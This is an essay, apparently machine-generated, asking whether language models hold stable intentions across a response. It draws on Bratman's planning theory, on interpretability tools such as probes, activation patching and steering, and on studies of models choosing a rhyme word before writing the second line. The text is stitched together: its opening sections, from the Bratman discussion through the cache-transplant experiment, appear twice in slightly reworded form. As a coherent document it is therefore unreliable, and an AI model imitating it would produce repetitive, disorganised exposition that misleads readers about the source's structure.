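# Do language models hold stable intentions across a response?

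## Intentions as commitments, and how a model's response is generated

In the philosophy of action, to intend something is to have settled on doing it. A person can intend to post a letter within the minute or to move abroad next year, and usually follows through without deciding again at every step. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers one small piece at a time, and the answers are full of sentences that read like statements of intention, such as "I'll start with the simplest case" or "let me try a substitution". Philosophers have long asked what makes a state an intention. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, have found ways to check whether a model holds information about text it has yet to write, and whether that information affects what it writes.

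Suppose someone asks a model to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The model writes that it will use induction, which means proving the claim for 1 and then showing that it carries over from each number to the next. It checks that 1 = 1², assumes the claim for n, and starts on n + 1. Then it writes "Wait", notes that every odd number 2k − 1 is the difference between k² and (k − 1)², and finishes in two lines by adding up the differences. Did the model ever intend to give the induction proof?

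The model may have intended to use induction and then changed course, as mathematicians often do. "By induction" may just have been a likely way for such an answer to begin, with no intention behind it. Or the model may have intended only to prove the theorem, with induction as a provisional means. The transcript fits all three possibilities. To tell them apart, we need an account of what an intention does besides being announced, and some knowledge of how the model generated the text.

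### Bratman's planning theory

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of what intentions do over time. Many earlier philosophers had started from intentional action, asking what makes raising an arm something a person does on purpose, and hoped to explain the rest in terms of desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman pointed out that someone who is turning the key would hardly say she intends to start the car, because she is already starting it. People talk of intending most naturally when they have yet to act. Bratman therefore began with future-directed intention, a commitment now to do something later, and left the intention with which a person is already acting for afterward.

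Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), which summarizes the theory, uses a trip home as its running example. A traveller staying at a hotel intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Bratman gives two reasons for her to form this intention in advance rather than wait until Sunday to decide. First, deliberation takes time and effort, and she may have little of either to spare on Sunday evening, so it helps if her thinking on Thursday can shape what she does then. Second, other things depend on the flight, including her own plans for the weekend and those of the spouse who will meet her at the airport.

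The intention controls conduct. If she plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, she will normally at least try to take one. The intention also resists reconsideration. She doesn't weigh Sunday against Monday every time she passes the front desk. By default she leaves the question settled, and she reopens it when something relevant changes. Bratman treats this resistance as a defining feature of intention and has a detailed theory of when reconsidering is reasonable.

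The other roles concern her further thinking. Because she intends to fly, she has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, which she had no particular reason to consider before. Her plans also filter the options. The afternoon limousine would get her there, but she has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so she rules it out before comparing prices. She then weighs speed against cost in choosing between the cab and the bus.

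Two norms go with these roles. Consistency requires that she could carry out all her plans together if her beliefs were true. Means-end coherence requires her to fill in the steps of her plans as the time for them approaches. Plans in this theory are nearly always partial, so on Thursday the traveller can be fully committed to Sunday's flight without knowing how she will reach the airport. Leaving the means open becomes a fault only when she believes that she has to settle them now. So if a model has not worked out line five of a proof while it writes line one, that alone is not evidence that it lacks an intention.

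Desires are different. The traveller can rationally want to fly home on Sunday and also want to stay for a party on Monday, knowing that she can't do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. Even if she wants the Sunday flight more than any other option, she may still be undecided. In this theory, commitment consists of two features that desires lack: an intention settles what she will do, and it stays settled unless there is reason to reconsider.

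Intentions also differ from predictions. She may be quite sure that she will fall asleep on the plane without planning to, and she doesn't have to work out how to do it. The distinction is not sharp, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), many philosophers think that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, which would explain why "I intend to fly on Sunday, but I might not" sounds odd. But believing that she will be on the plane would not by itself lead her to look for a cab. This difference is easy to miss with language models because pretraining teaches them to predict text. An observer may be able to predict how a model's answer will end, but that doesn't establish whether the model has anything like a commitment to that ending.

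Some philosophers call the theory's norms of consistency and coherence a myth and think that the ordinary reasons for and against each action are enough without them. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because one can check whether a state filters out options without deciding whether it ought to. A challenge from followers of Elizabeth Anscombe is harder to set aside, because they doubt that intending is a state of mind. On their view, someone who intends to fly on Sunday is already in the process of flying on Sunday, even if they have barely begun. If they are right, a model's internals are the wrong place to look for intending, and the half-written induction would be the best evidence available, provided that writing it was an intentional action. Most work in the field, including Bratman's, treats intention as a mental state, and experiments on models can test that version much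 more easily.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, used the theory to design an artificial agent with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. A compatibility filter blocks options that clash with existing plans, and an override lets some of them through when circumstances are urgent enough. The designer has to tune the override. If it triggers too easily, the plans save no deliberation, and if it triggers too rarely, the agent carries on after events that should have stopped it. One can point to the intentions in such a program, though Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously*, cautions that the word "intention" then means much less than it does in everyday life. A language model has no such separate store, so if it has anything like an intention, the evidence will have to come from what it does.

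### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampling routine picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. If "all" was added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. This process repeats until the routine picks a special token that marks the end.

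The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For a prompt c and a response of T tokens,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

People sometimes take this formula to show that models cannot plan, since each factor concerns a single token. It shows no such thing. The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any process that produces sequences, including a mathematician who has the entire proof in mind before writing a word. It leaves open how much of the later text the computation behind an early token took into account. It doesn't show that models do plan, either. (Generation in this left-to-right manner is the predominant design, as *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) notes. Diffusion language models, which work on many positions together, would need a separate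 discussion.)

The draw that picks each word happens outside the network, and an adjustable setting called temperature controls how much chance it involves. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, halving the temperature raises the most likely word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and cutting the temperature to a tenth raises it to 0.95, all from the same scores. In the proof, suppose that just before the word "induction" the model gives that word a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest among other methods. At that point the model only leans toward induction. The draw settles the method, and every later step takes it as given. If the model is then committed to induction, the commitment came from announcing it. With a probability of 0.999, the model might have been committed before the draw, though a high probability might reflect only how proofs of this kind usually open.

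The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, do not change while it answers. According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting a model changes only the context and the activations, the numbers the network computes at each token. So anything that persists from the first line of the proof to the fifth must be carried in the text or the activations, or be produced again each time.

Later tokens can draw on earlier activations through a mechanism called attention, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, set out step by step. Each token passes through a stack of blocks, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. In each block, the token at position i produces a query vector q, and every position j up to and including i offers a key vector k and a value vector v. The network scores each earlier position by how well its key matches the query, turns the scores into weights that add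 up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where d_k is the length of the key vectors. Many such heads run side by side, and different heads can pick up different things. Information flows only forward, from earlier positions to later ones. Because the keys and values of past tokens never change, the software keeps them in a store called the key-value cache, which, as *Cartridges* (2025) describes, grows by one entry with every token and spares the model from computing them again.

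The activations this cache stores at each position can hold a great deal that a reader could not see in the visible word, but they depend only on the model's weights and the text up to that position. If we delete the cache and run the same text through the model again, we get the same activations, apart from rounding differences. The only randomness is in sampling the tokens, and every sampled token appears in the text. So without outside intervention, a model cannot store different decisions for the same text on different runs.

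### What could persist, and where

The simplest way for an intention to persist is through the text already written. Once the model has written "by induction", it can use those words when generating later tokens, just as the traveller could keep to her flight because her bedside calendar has "fly home" under Sunday.

Stored activations could also carry a decision through the response. While processing the question or the first words of its reply, the model may have computed something about the upcoming proof that those words do not express, and it may use that information, through attention, when generating later tokens. This is the closest of the possibilities to ordinary memory of a decision.

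It is also possible that only the circumstances persist from step to step. The model has the same question and the same weights at every step, so it may arrive at "induction" each time without having kept the earlier result. Similarly, a traveller who can't remember her decisions might work out each morning, from the same fares and appointments, that Sunday is the best day to leave. She would look steadfast, but she has no commitment in Bratman's sense, because she reopens the question every day. Bratman makes a closely related distinction about people. If an intention survives only because the reasons for it still outweigh the alternatives, its stability comes from those reasons and is not the kind his theory is about.

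In practice the three mix. A model that computes its method afresh still reads stored activations, because attention gives it no other access to earlier text. The difference is whether those activations already hold the choice of method, such as induction, or only the facts from which the choice follows again, such as that the question concerns odd numbers and all n.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two reasons why an early token might carry information useful for later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one step that is useless for that step but useful later, whereas with "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the present token happens to help with later ones too. The researchers trained models so that no early step could learn to serve a later one, and compared these with normally trained models. They found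 clear pre-caching on an artificial task. On ordinary language the results looked more like breadcrumbs, with pre-caching increasing in larger models. A breadcrumb can still influence later tokens, but it is a weaker candidate for a plan, because the model need not have computed it for a later step.

### Reading activations and changing them

Since the text fixes the activations, no amount of watching a model run will separate these carriers. Researchers have to interfere.

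Researchers can easily test whether the written text carries the model's choice of method. They change the word "induction" to "contradiction" in its half-finished reply and let it continue. This technique is called prefill when the inserted text appears in the reply as if the model had written it. If the model then argues by contradiction, the text was enough to carry the method. But the new words also produce new activations from that point on, so the test can't show that the text was the only carrier. Showing that requires keeping the text fixed and examining the activations.

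The basic tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from many responses, say at the end of the question, and trains the probe to predict which method each response went on to use. If the probe then predicts the method in new responses well above chance, the activations contained information about the method before the response began. Predicting later text this way can be hard. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on general text to predict tokens at increasing distances. Accuracy fell steadily, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each word is. A probe's success at a greater distance on a special task is therefore worth explaining.

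But a probe can decode information from a model's activations that the model may not use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but no one would want to call that planning. The distinction between prediction and intention applies here too, because a researcher can predict a model's output without the model intending it.

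Researchers change activations during generation to find out what the model uses. In steering, they add or subtract a direction that represents a concept. In patching, they replace the activations at one spot with those from another run, such as one on a question that leads to a different proof. If the output becomes more like the other run's, the activations at that spot help determine the output.

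Ma and Rui show most clearly why both kinds of evidence are necessary. They had models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, write the second line of a rhyming couplet. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But patching the line break substantially changed the rhyme in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. In the others, changing the rhyme required patching the last word of the first line, which the second line must rhyme with. Information about the rhyme was present at the line break in those models, but they still relied on the original word. This looks much more like working out the rhyme from that word than keeping to a stored choice.

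*Latent Introspection* (2026) tests whether cached activations can carry information by themselves, with the text held fixed. The experimenters fix the words of a conversation's first exchange in advance, and steer the model towards a concept only while it builds the cache for that exchange. They then switch the steering off, ask the model whether anyone has injected a concept, and measure the probability of "yes". Because the steering did not affect the wording and has stopped by the time the model answers, any trace of the concept has to come through the cache.

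*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies content that a model computed for itself. The model has to recall a fact with a numerical value and add a given number to it, with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. The experimenters took 500 pairs of problems that shared the given number but differed in the fact, and transplanted only the cache entries for the dots from one problem (the donor) into the other. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. In a version where the model had to compute the value rather than just recall it, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The dots were identical in both problems, so the difference can only have come through the activations. In the computed-value version, the transplant changed the model's answer about 35% of the time but produced the donor's answer in only about 6% of cases,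 so most of the changes were damage. Damage shows that the patched positions matter, but to show what they hold, a patch has to produce the donor's answer.

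## Intentions as commitments, and how a model's response is generated

In the philosophy of action, an intention is the state of having settled on doing something. A person can intend to post a letter within the minute or to move abroad next year, and usually carries the intention through without deciding again at every step. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers one small piece at a time, and those answers often include sentences that read like announcements of intention, such as "I'll start with the simplest case" or "let me try a substitution". Philosophers have long asked what makes a state an intention. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, have found ways to check whether a model holds information about text it has yet to write, and whether that information affects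 what it writes.

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The model writes that it will use induction, which means proving the claim for 1 and then showing that it carries over from each number to the next. It checks that 1 = 1², assumes the claim for n, and starts on n + 1. Then it writes "Wait", writes that every odd number 2k − 1 equals k² − (k − 1)², and finishes in two lines by adding up these differences. Did it ever intend to give the induction proof?

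The model may have intended to use induction and then changed course, as mathematicians often do. Perhaps "by induction" was just a likely way for such an answer to begin, with no intention behind it. Or the model may have intended only to prove the theorem, with induction as a provisional means. The transcript is consistent with all three. To tell them apart, we need an account of what an intention does besides being announced, and some knowledge of how the model generated the text.

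### Bratman's planning theory

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of what intentions do over time in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Many earlier philosophers had begun by asking what makes an action intentional, such as raising an arm on purpose, and hoped to explain the rest of intention in terms of desires and beliefs. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) notes that someone turning the key would hardly say she intends to start the car, because she is already starting it. People more naturally speak of intending to do what they have not yet begun. Bratman therefore began with future-directed intention, a commitment now to do something later, before considering the intention with which a person is already acting.

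Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), which summarizes his theory, uses the running example of a traveller at a hotel who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Bratman gives two reasons for her to form this intention in advance rather than wait until Sunday to decide. Deliberation takes time and effort, and she may have little of either to spare on Sunday evening, so it helps if her thinking on Thursday can shape what she does then. Other plans also depend on the flight, including her own for the weekend and those of the spouse who will meet her at the airport.

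Once she has formed the intention, it controls her conduct. If she plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, she normally at least tries to take one. The intention also resists reconsideration, which means reopening the question it settled. By default, she doesn't weigh Sunday against Monday again every time she passes the front desk, but she does reconsider when something relevant changes. Bratman treats this resistance as a defining feature of intention and has a detailed theory of when reconsidering is reasonable.

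The other roles concern her further thinking. Because she intends to fly, she has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, a question she had no particular reason to consider before. Her plans also rule out some of the answers. The afternoon limousine would get her there, but she has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so she rules it out before comparing prices. She then chooses between the cab and the bus by weighing speed against cost.

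Two norms go with these roles. Consistency requires that she could carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true. Means-end coherence requires her to fill in the steps of her plans as the time for them approaches. Plans in this theory are nearly always partial. On Thursday the traveller can be fully committed to Sunday's flight without knowing how she will reach the airport. Leaving the means open is a fault only when she believes that she has to settle them now. So if a model has not worked out line five of a proof while it writes line one, that alone is not evidence that it lacks an intention.

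Desires work differently. The traveller can want to fly home on Sunday and also want to stay for a party on Monday, knowing that she can't do both, without being irrational, but it would be a mistake to intend both. Even if she wants the Sunday flight more than any other option, she may still be deciding whether to take it. In this theory, commitment consists of two features that desires lack. An intention settles what she will do, and it stays settled unless there is reason to reconsider.

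Intentions also differ from predictions. A traveler may be sure that she will fall asleep on the plane without planning to, and she doesn't have to work out how to make it happen. The boundary is not sharp. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, many philosophers think that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, which would explain why "I intend to fly on Sunday, but I might not" sounds odd. Still, believing that she will be on the plane would not by itself lead her to look for a cab. The distinction is easy to miss with language models because pretraining teaches them to predict text. An observer may be able to predict how a model's answer will end without knowing whether the model has anything like a commitment to ending it that way.

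Some philosophers call the theory's norms of consistency and coherence a myth and think that the ordinary reasons for and against each action are enough without them. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute, because one can check whether a state filters out options without deciding whether it ought to. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe raise a more awkward challenge, because they doubt that intending is a state of mind. On their view, someone who intends to fly on Sunday is already in the process of flying on Sunday, even if they have barely begun. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for a state of intending in a model's internals, and the half-written induction would itself be the best evidence of intention available, provided that writing it was an intentional action. Most philosophers of action, including Bratman, treat intention as a mental state, which is much easier to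 test in experiments on models.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. A compatibility filter blocks options that clash with existing plans, and an override lets some of them through when circumstances are pressing enough. The designer has to tune the override, because if it is too sensitive the plans save no deliberation, and if it is not sensitive enough the agent carries on despite events that should have stopped it. The intentions in such a program are easy to locate, though Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, cautions that the word then means much less than it does in everyday life. A language model is not built with a separate store for intentions,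 so evidence that it has anything like an intention has to come from what it does.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampling routine picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. If "all" was added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The process repeats until the routine picks a special token that marks the end.

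The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For a prompt c and a response of T tokens,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

It is easy to read this formula as proof that models cannot plan, since each factor concerns a single token. It proves no such thing. The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any process that produces sequences, including a mathematician who has the entire proof in mind before writing a word. It leaves open how much of the later text the computation behind an early token took into account. (Generation in this left-to-right manner is the predominant design, as *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) notes. Diffusion language models, which work on many positions together, would need a separate discussion.)

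The draw that selects each word happens outside the network, and an adjustable setting called temperature governs how much chance it involves. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, halving the temperature raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.59, and cutting the temperature to a tenth raises it to 0.95, all from the same underlying scores. In the proof example, suppose the model gives the word "induction" a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest among other methods. At that point the model has only a leaning toward induction. The draw settles the method, and every later step can take it as given. If there is a commitment in this case, announcing the method created it. With a probability of 0.999, the model might have been committed before the draw, though such a high probability might reflect only how proofs of this kind usually open.

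The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, do not change while it answers. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting a model changes only the context and the activations, the numbers the network computes internally at each token. So whatever lasts from the first line of the proof to the fifth must persist in the text or the activations, or form again each time.

Later tokens can draw on earlier activations through a mechanism called attention, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, set out step by step. Each token passes through a stack of blocks, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. In each block, the token at position i produces a query vector q, and every position j up to and including i offers a key vector k and a value vector v. The network scores each position by how well its key matches the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and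 takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where d_k is the length of the key vectors. Many such heads run side by side, and different heads can pick up different things. Information flows only forward, from earlier positions to later ones. Because the keys and values of past tokens never change, the software keeps them in a store called the key-value cache, which, as *Cartridges* (2025) describes, grows with every token and spares the model from computing them again.

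The activations cached at each position can hold a great deal that a reader couldn't see in the visible word, perhaps including a decision. But they depend only on the model's weights and the text up to that point. Deleting the cache and running the same text through the model again produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. Chance enters only when tokens are sampled, and every sampled token appears in the text. Without outside intervention, the model therefore cannot hold different hidden decisions on two occasions when the text is the same.

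### What could persist, and where

The simplest way for an intention to persist is in the written text. Once the model has written "by induction", it can use those words when generating later tokens, just as the traveller could keep to her Sunday flight because "fly home" is written on the calendar by her bed.

Stored activations are another way a decision could carry through a response. While processing the question or the first words of its reply, the model may have computed something about the coming proof that those words do not express, and it may use that information through attention when generating later tokens. Of these mechanisms, this is the closest to ordinary memory of a decision.

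It is also possible that only the circumstances persist. At every step the model has the same question in its context and the same weights, so it may arrive at "induction" again and again without having kept the result. Similarly, a traveller who can't remember her decisions might work out each morning, from the same fares and appointments, that Sunday is the best day to leave. She would look steadfast, but she has no commitment in Bratman's sense because she reopens the question every day. Bratman makes a closely related distinction about people. If an intention survives only because the reasons still favour it, its stability comes from those reasons, which is not the kind of stability his theory is about.

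In practice, the carriers overlap. A model that computes its method again still reads stored activations, because attention gives it no other access to earlier text. The distinction depends on whether the activations at earlier positions encode a choice already made, such as using induction, or only the information from which the model can make that choice again, such as the fact that the question concerns odd numbers and all n.

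Information at an early token may be useful later even if the model did not compute it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished "pre-caching", where a model computes something that is useless for the current step but useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where whatever helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones. For comparison, they trained models so that early steps were never adjusted for the benefit of later ones. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task. On ordinary language the results looked more like breadcrumbs, though pre-caching increased in larger models. A breadcrumb can still influence later tokens, but it is a weaker candidate for a plan because the model need not have computed it for their benefit.

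### Reading activations and changing them

Since the text fixes the activations, no amount of watching a model run will separate these carriers. Researchers have to interfere.

Researchers can easily test the role of the written text by changing the word "induction" to "contradiction" in the model's half-finished reply and letting it continue. This is a form of prefill, which is text that someone else places in the reply as if the model had written it. If the model then argues by contradiction, the edited text was enough to determine the method. But the new word also changes the model's activations from that point on, so the test can't show that the visible text determined the method by itself. Showing that would require keeping the text fixed and examining the activations.

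The basic tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from many responses, say at the end of the question, and trains the probe to predict which method each response went on to use. If the probe then predicts the method in new responses well above chance, the activations already contained information about the method at that point. Predicting later text this way is difficult. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on general text to predict tokens at increasing distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did about as well as a baseline that uses only how common each word is. A probe that succeeds at that distance on a special task therefore needs an explanation.

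But a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task involves no planning. The distinction between prediction and intention applies here too, because a researcher can predict what a model will write without the model intending to write it.

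To find out what the model uses, researchers change activations during generation. In steering, they add or subtract a direction that represents a concept. In patching, they replace the activations at one spot with those from another run, such as a run on a question that leads to a different proof. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the activations at that spot help determine the output.

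Ma and Rui show why probes need this backing. They had models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, write the second line of a rhyming couplet. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But patching the line break redirected the rhyme in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. In the others, the patch had to be applied to the last word of the first line, which the second line must rhyme with. Those models relied on that word even though the information was available at the line break, which looks much more like working out the rhyme from that word than keeping to a stored choice.

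*Latent Introspection* (2026) tests whether stored activations can carry information by themselves when the text is held fixed. The experimenters steer a model towards a concept only while it builds the cache for the first exchange of a conversation, whose words they hold fixed. They then switch the steering off, ask the model whether anyone has injected a concept, and measure the probability of "yes". Because the steering never changes the wording, any trace of it must come through the cache.

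*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies content that a model computed for itself. The model has to recall a fact with a numerical value and add a given number to it, with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. The experimenters took 500 pairs of these problems that shared the given number but differed in the fact, and transplanted only the cache entries for the dots from one problem into the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the donor problem rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking. In a version where the model had to compute the value and not just recall it, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The dots are the same in both problems, so the difference can only have come through the activations. In the version with the computed value, the transplant changed the model's answer about 35% of the time, but the model gave the donor's answer in only about 6% of cases. Most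 of the changes therefore led to some other answer, which is weaker evidence because it shows that the cache entries matter but not what they contain.

If the model instead computes the outcome afresh at later steps, overwriting the supposed decision at an early position should leave the outcome unchanged, while changing the information it is computed from should change it. A single overwrite that has no effect doesn't establish fresh computation, since the model may hold the same information in several places.

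Even a state that causes the right outcome may fall short of a plan. The traveller's intention gets her onto the plane partly by getting her into a cab beforehand. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning similarly requires a representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words before it so that they fit. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first. In Qwen-3 models that got this right, switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely. By contrast, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may form at the word "Texas" and cause "Austin" two words later, but the model would have written "is" without it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, which suppresses the representation of the future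 word, regenerates the text, and checks whether the words leading up to it change.

Put together with Bratman's roles, these methods give six questions to ask of anything in a model that might be an intention.

1. What does the state represent? It could be a particular word, a method of proof, a final answer, or just the general topic, and a probe that separates induction from contradiction may really be separating two kinds of question.
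2. How early is it there? If nothing favours induction until the word "induction" appears, the text may be carrying everything.
3. Does it cause the output? This is the counterpart of controlling conduct, and only steering, patching or some other intervention can answer it.
4. Does it shape the steps between? An intention poses problems about means, so a model committed to induction should set up its notation in a way that suits induction, before the inductive step needs it.
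5. Does it exclude rivals? A model may represent several methods side by side, each with some pull on the output. That resembles a set of competing desires, and it starts to resemble an intention when one of them keeps the others from shaping what comes next.
6. What dislodges it? The traveller gives up Sunday's flight if the airline cancels it, and keeps it if a colleague mentions a good restaurant. A state that any stray word can overturn has settled very little. One that survives the discovery that the proof cannot work is not behaving like an intention either, since nobody can rationally intend what she believes she cannot do.

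## Rhyming couplets whose last word is chosen early

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the end of the first line and make sense after the words before it. A writer can improvise, writing the second line as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or plan, choosing the rhyme first and writing a line that leads up to it. The finished couplet may be the same either way, just as the transcript of the odd-numbers proof fits several accounts of how it was produced. But a couplet is much easier to experiment on than a proof, because researchers know in advance roughly where the important word will fall and can check whether it rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary.

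### "Rabbit" before the second line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, settling on "rabbit" only at the last moment because it fit both the rhyme and the topic.

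The researchers looked for the cause with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation using 30 million units called features. A feature stays inactive on most text and often responds to something a person can name, such as a particular word or rhyme sound. The researchers traced the output "rabbit" back to the features that had contributed to it. An important group was active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features later supported the features that produced "rabbit".

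Because the tracing runs on the imitation, it only suggests how the real model works. So Lindsey and colleagues changed these features in Haiku and looked at what it wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, "habit" became a much more common ending. They also suppressed both words while injecting a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, and repeated this at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. (The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active nowhere else, so there was little to suppress at other positions, but "green" could in principle have had an effect anywhere.)

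The words leading up to the rhyme matter more to the question of intention than the rhyme itself. The researchers traced "like" back to the same "rabbit" features at the newline, which also promoted features that are active before comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and called the hunger "a powerful habit". So the features for the last word had also helped to choose a phrase that suits an animal, a few words earlier. The researchers then sampled 500 full lines under each intervention and found that the sentence structure changed to fit the new ending.

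The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This is the closest available figure to a success rate. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the original second line ended in "night". With "rabbit" injected, it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and with "green", it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

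These lines make sense and lead up to their endings, but they don't complete the rhyme, since neither "rabbit" nor "green" rhymes with "light". If the ending was chosen to make the couplet rhyme, a planner should have rejected both words. How much this shows depends on how strong the interventions were, which the researchers did not publish.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder lacks features for the words in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also report that their tracing gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they picked successes to publish. We know from the carrot couplet that Haiku can write towards a word, but not how often it does.

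Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested the same couplet on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the newline, the description mentioned rabbits repeatedly. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and used the difference between the two to steer the model at the newline. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers say that their edit did not give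 the model a fully coherent alternative plan. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training, and memorization of the published line would be enough to explain why "rabbit" appeared at the newline.

### A test for planning and improvising

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns the contrast into criteria that researchers can apply token by token. Its features come from sparse autoencoders, another tool for splitting activations into units that people can interpret. Suppose the model is about to write token y_n and will write y_m some time later. A feature f in layer l has a direction W_l[f], which makes some tokens more likely when added to the model's activations. The feature meets the first criterion, future-token encoding, if y_m is among the K tokens that this direction promotes most. The second criterion, precursor influence,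 requires an experiment. The researchers subtract a multiple of the direction from the activation x at an earlier position t,

$$x_{l,t}\;\leftarrow\;x_{l,t}-\alpha\,W_l[f],$$

and let the model continue from there. The next token y_n has to change, at least one token between y_n and y_m has to change, and y_m has to disappear from the text. A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. One that promotes y_m but affects the output only at the step just before it counts as improvisation.

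The researchers applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. After the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and nothing in its activations met both criteria. Features for the sound of "it" and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in this way.

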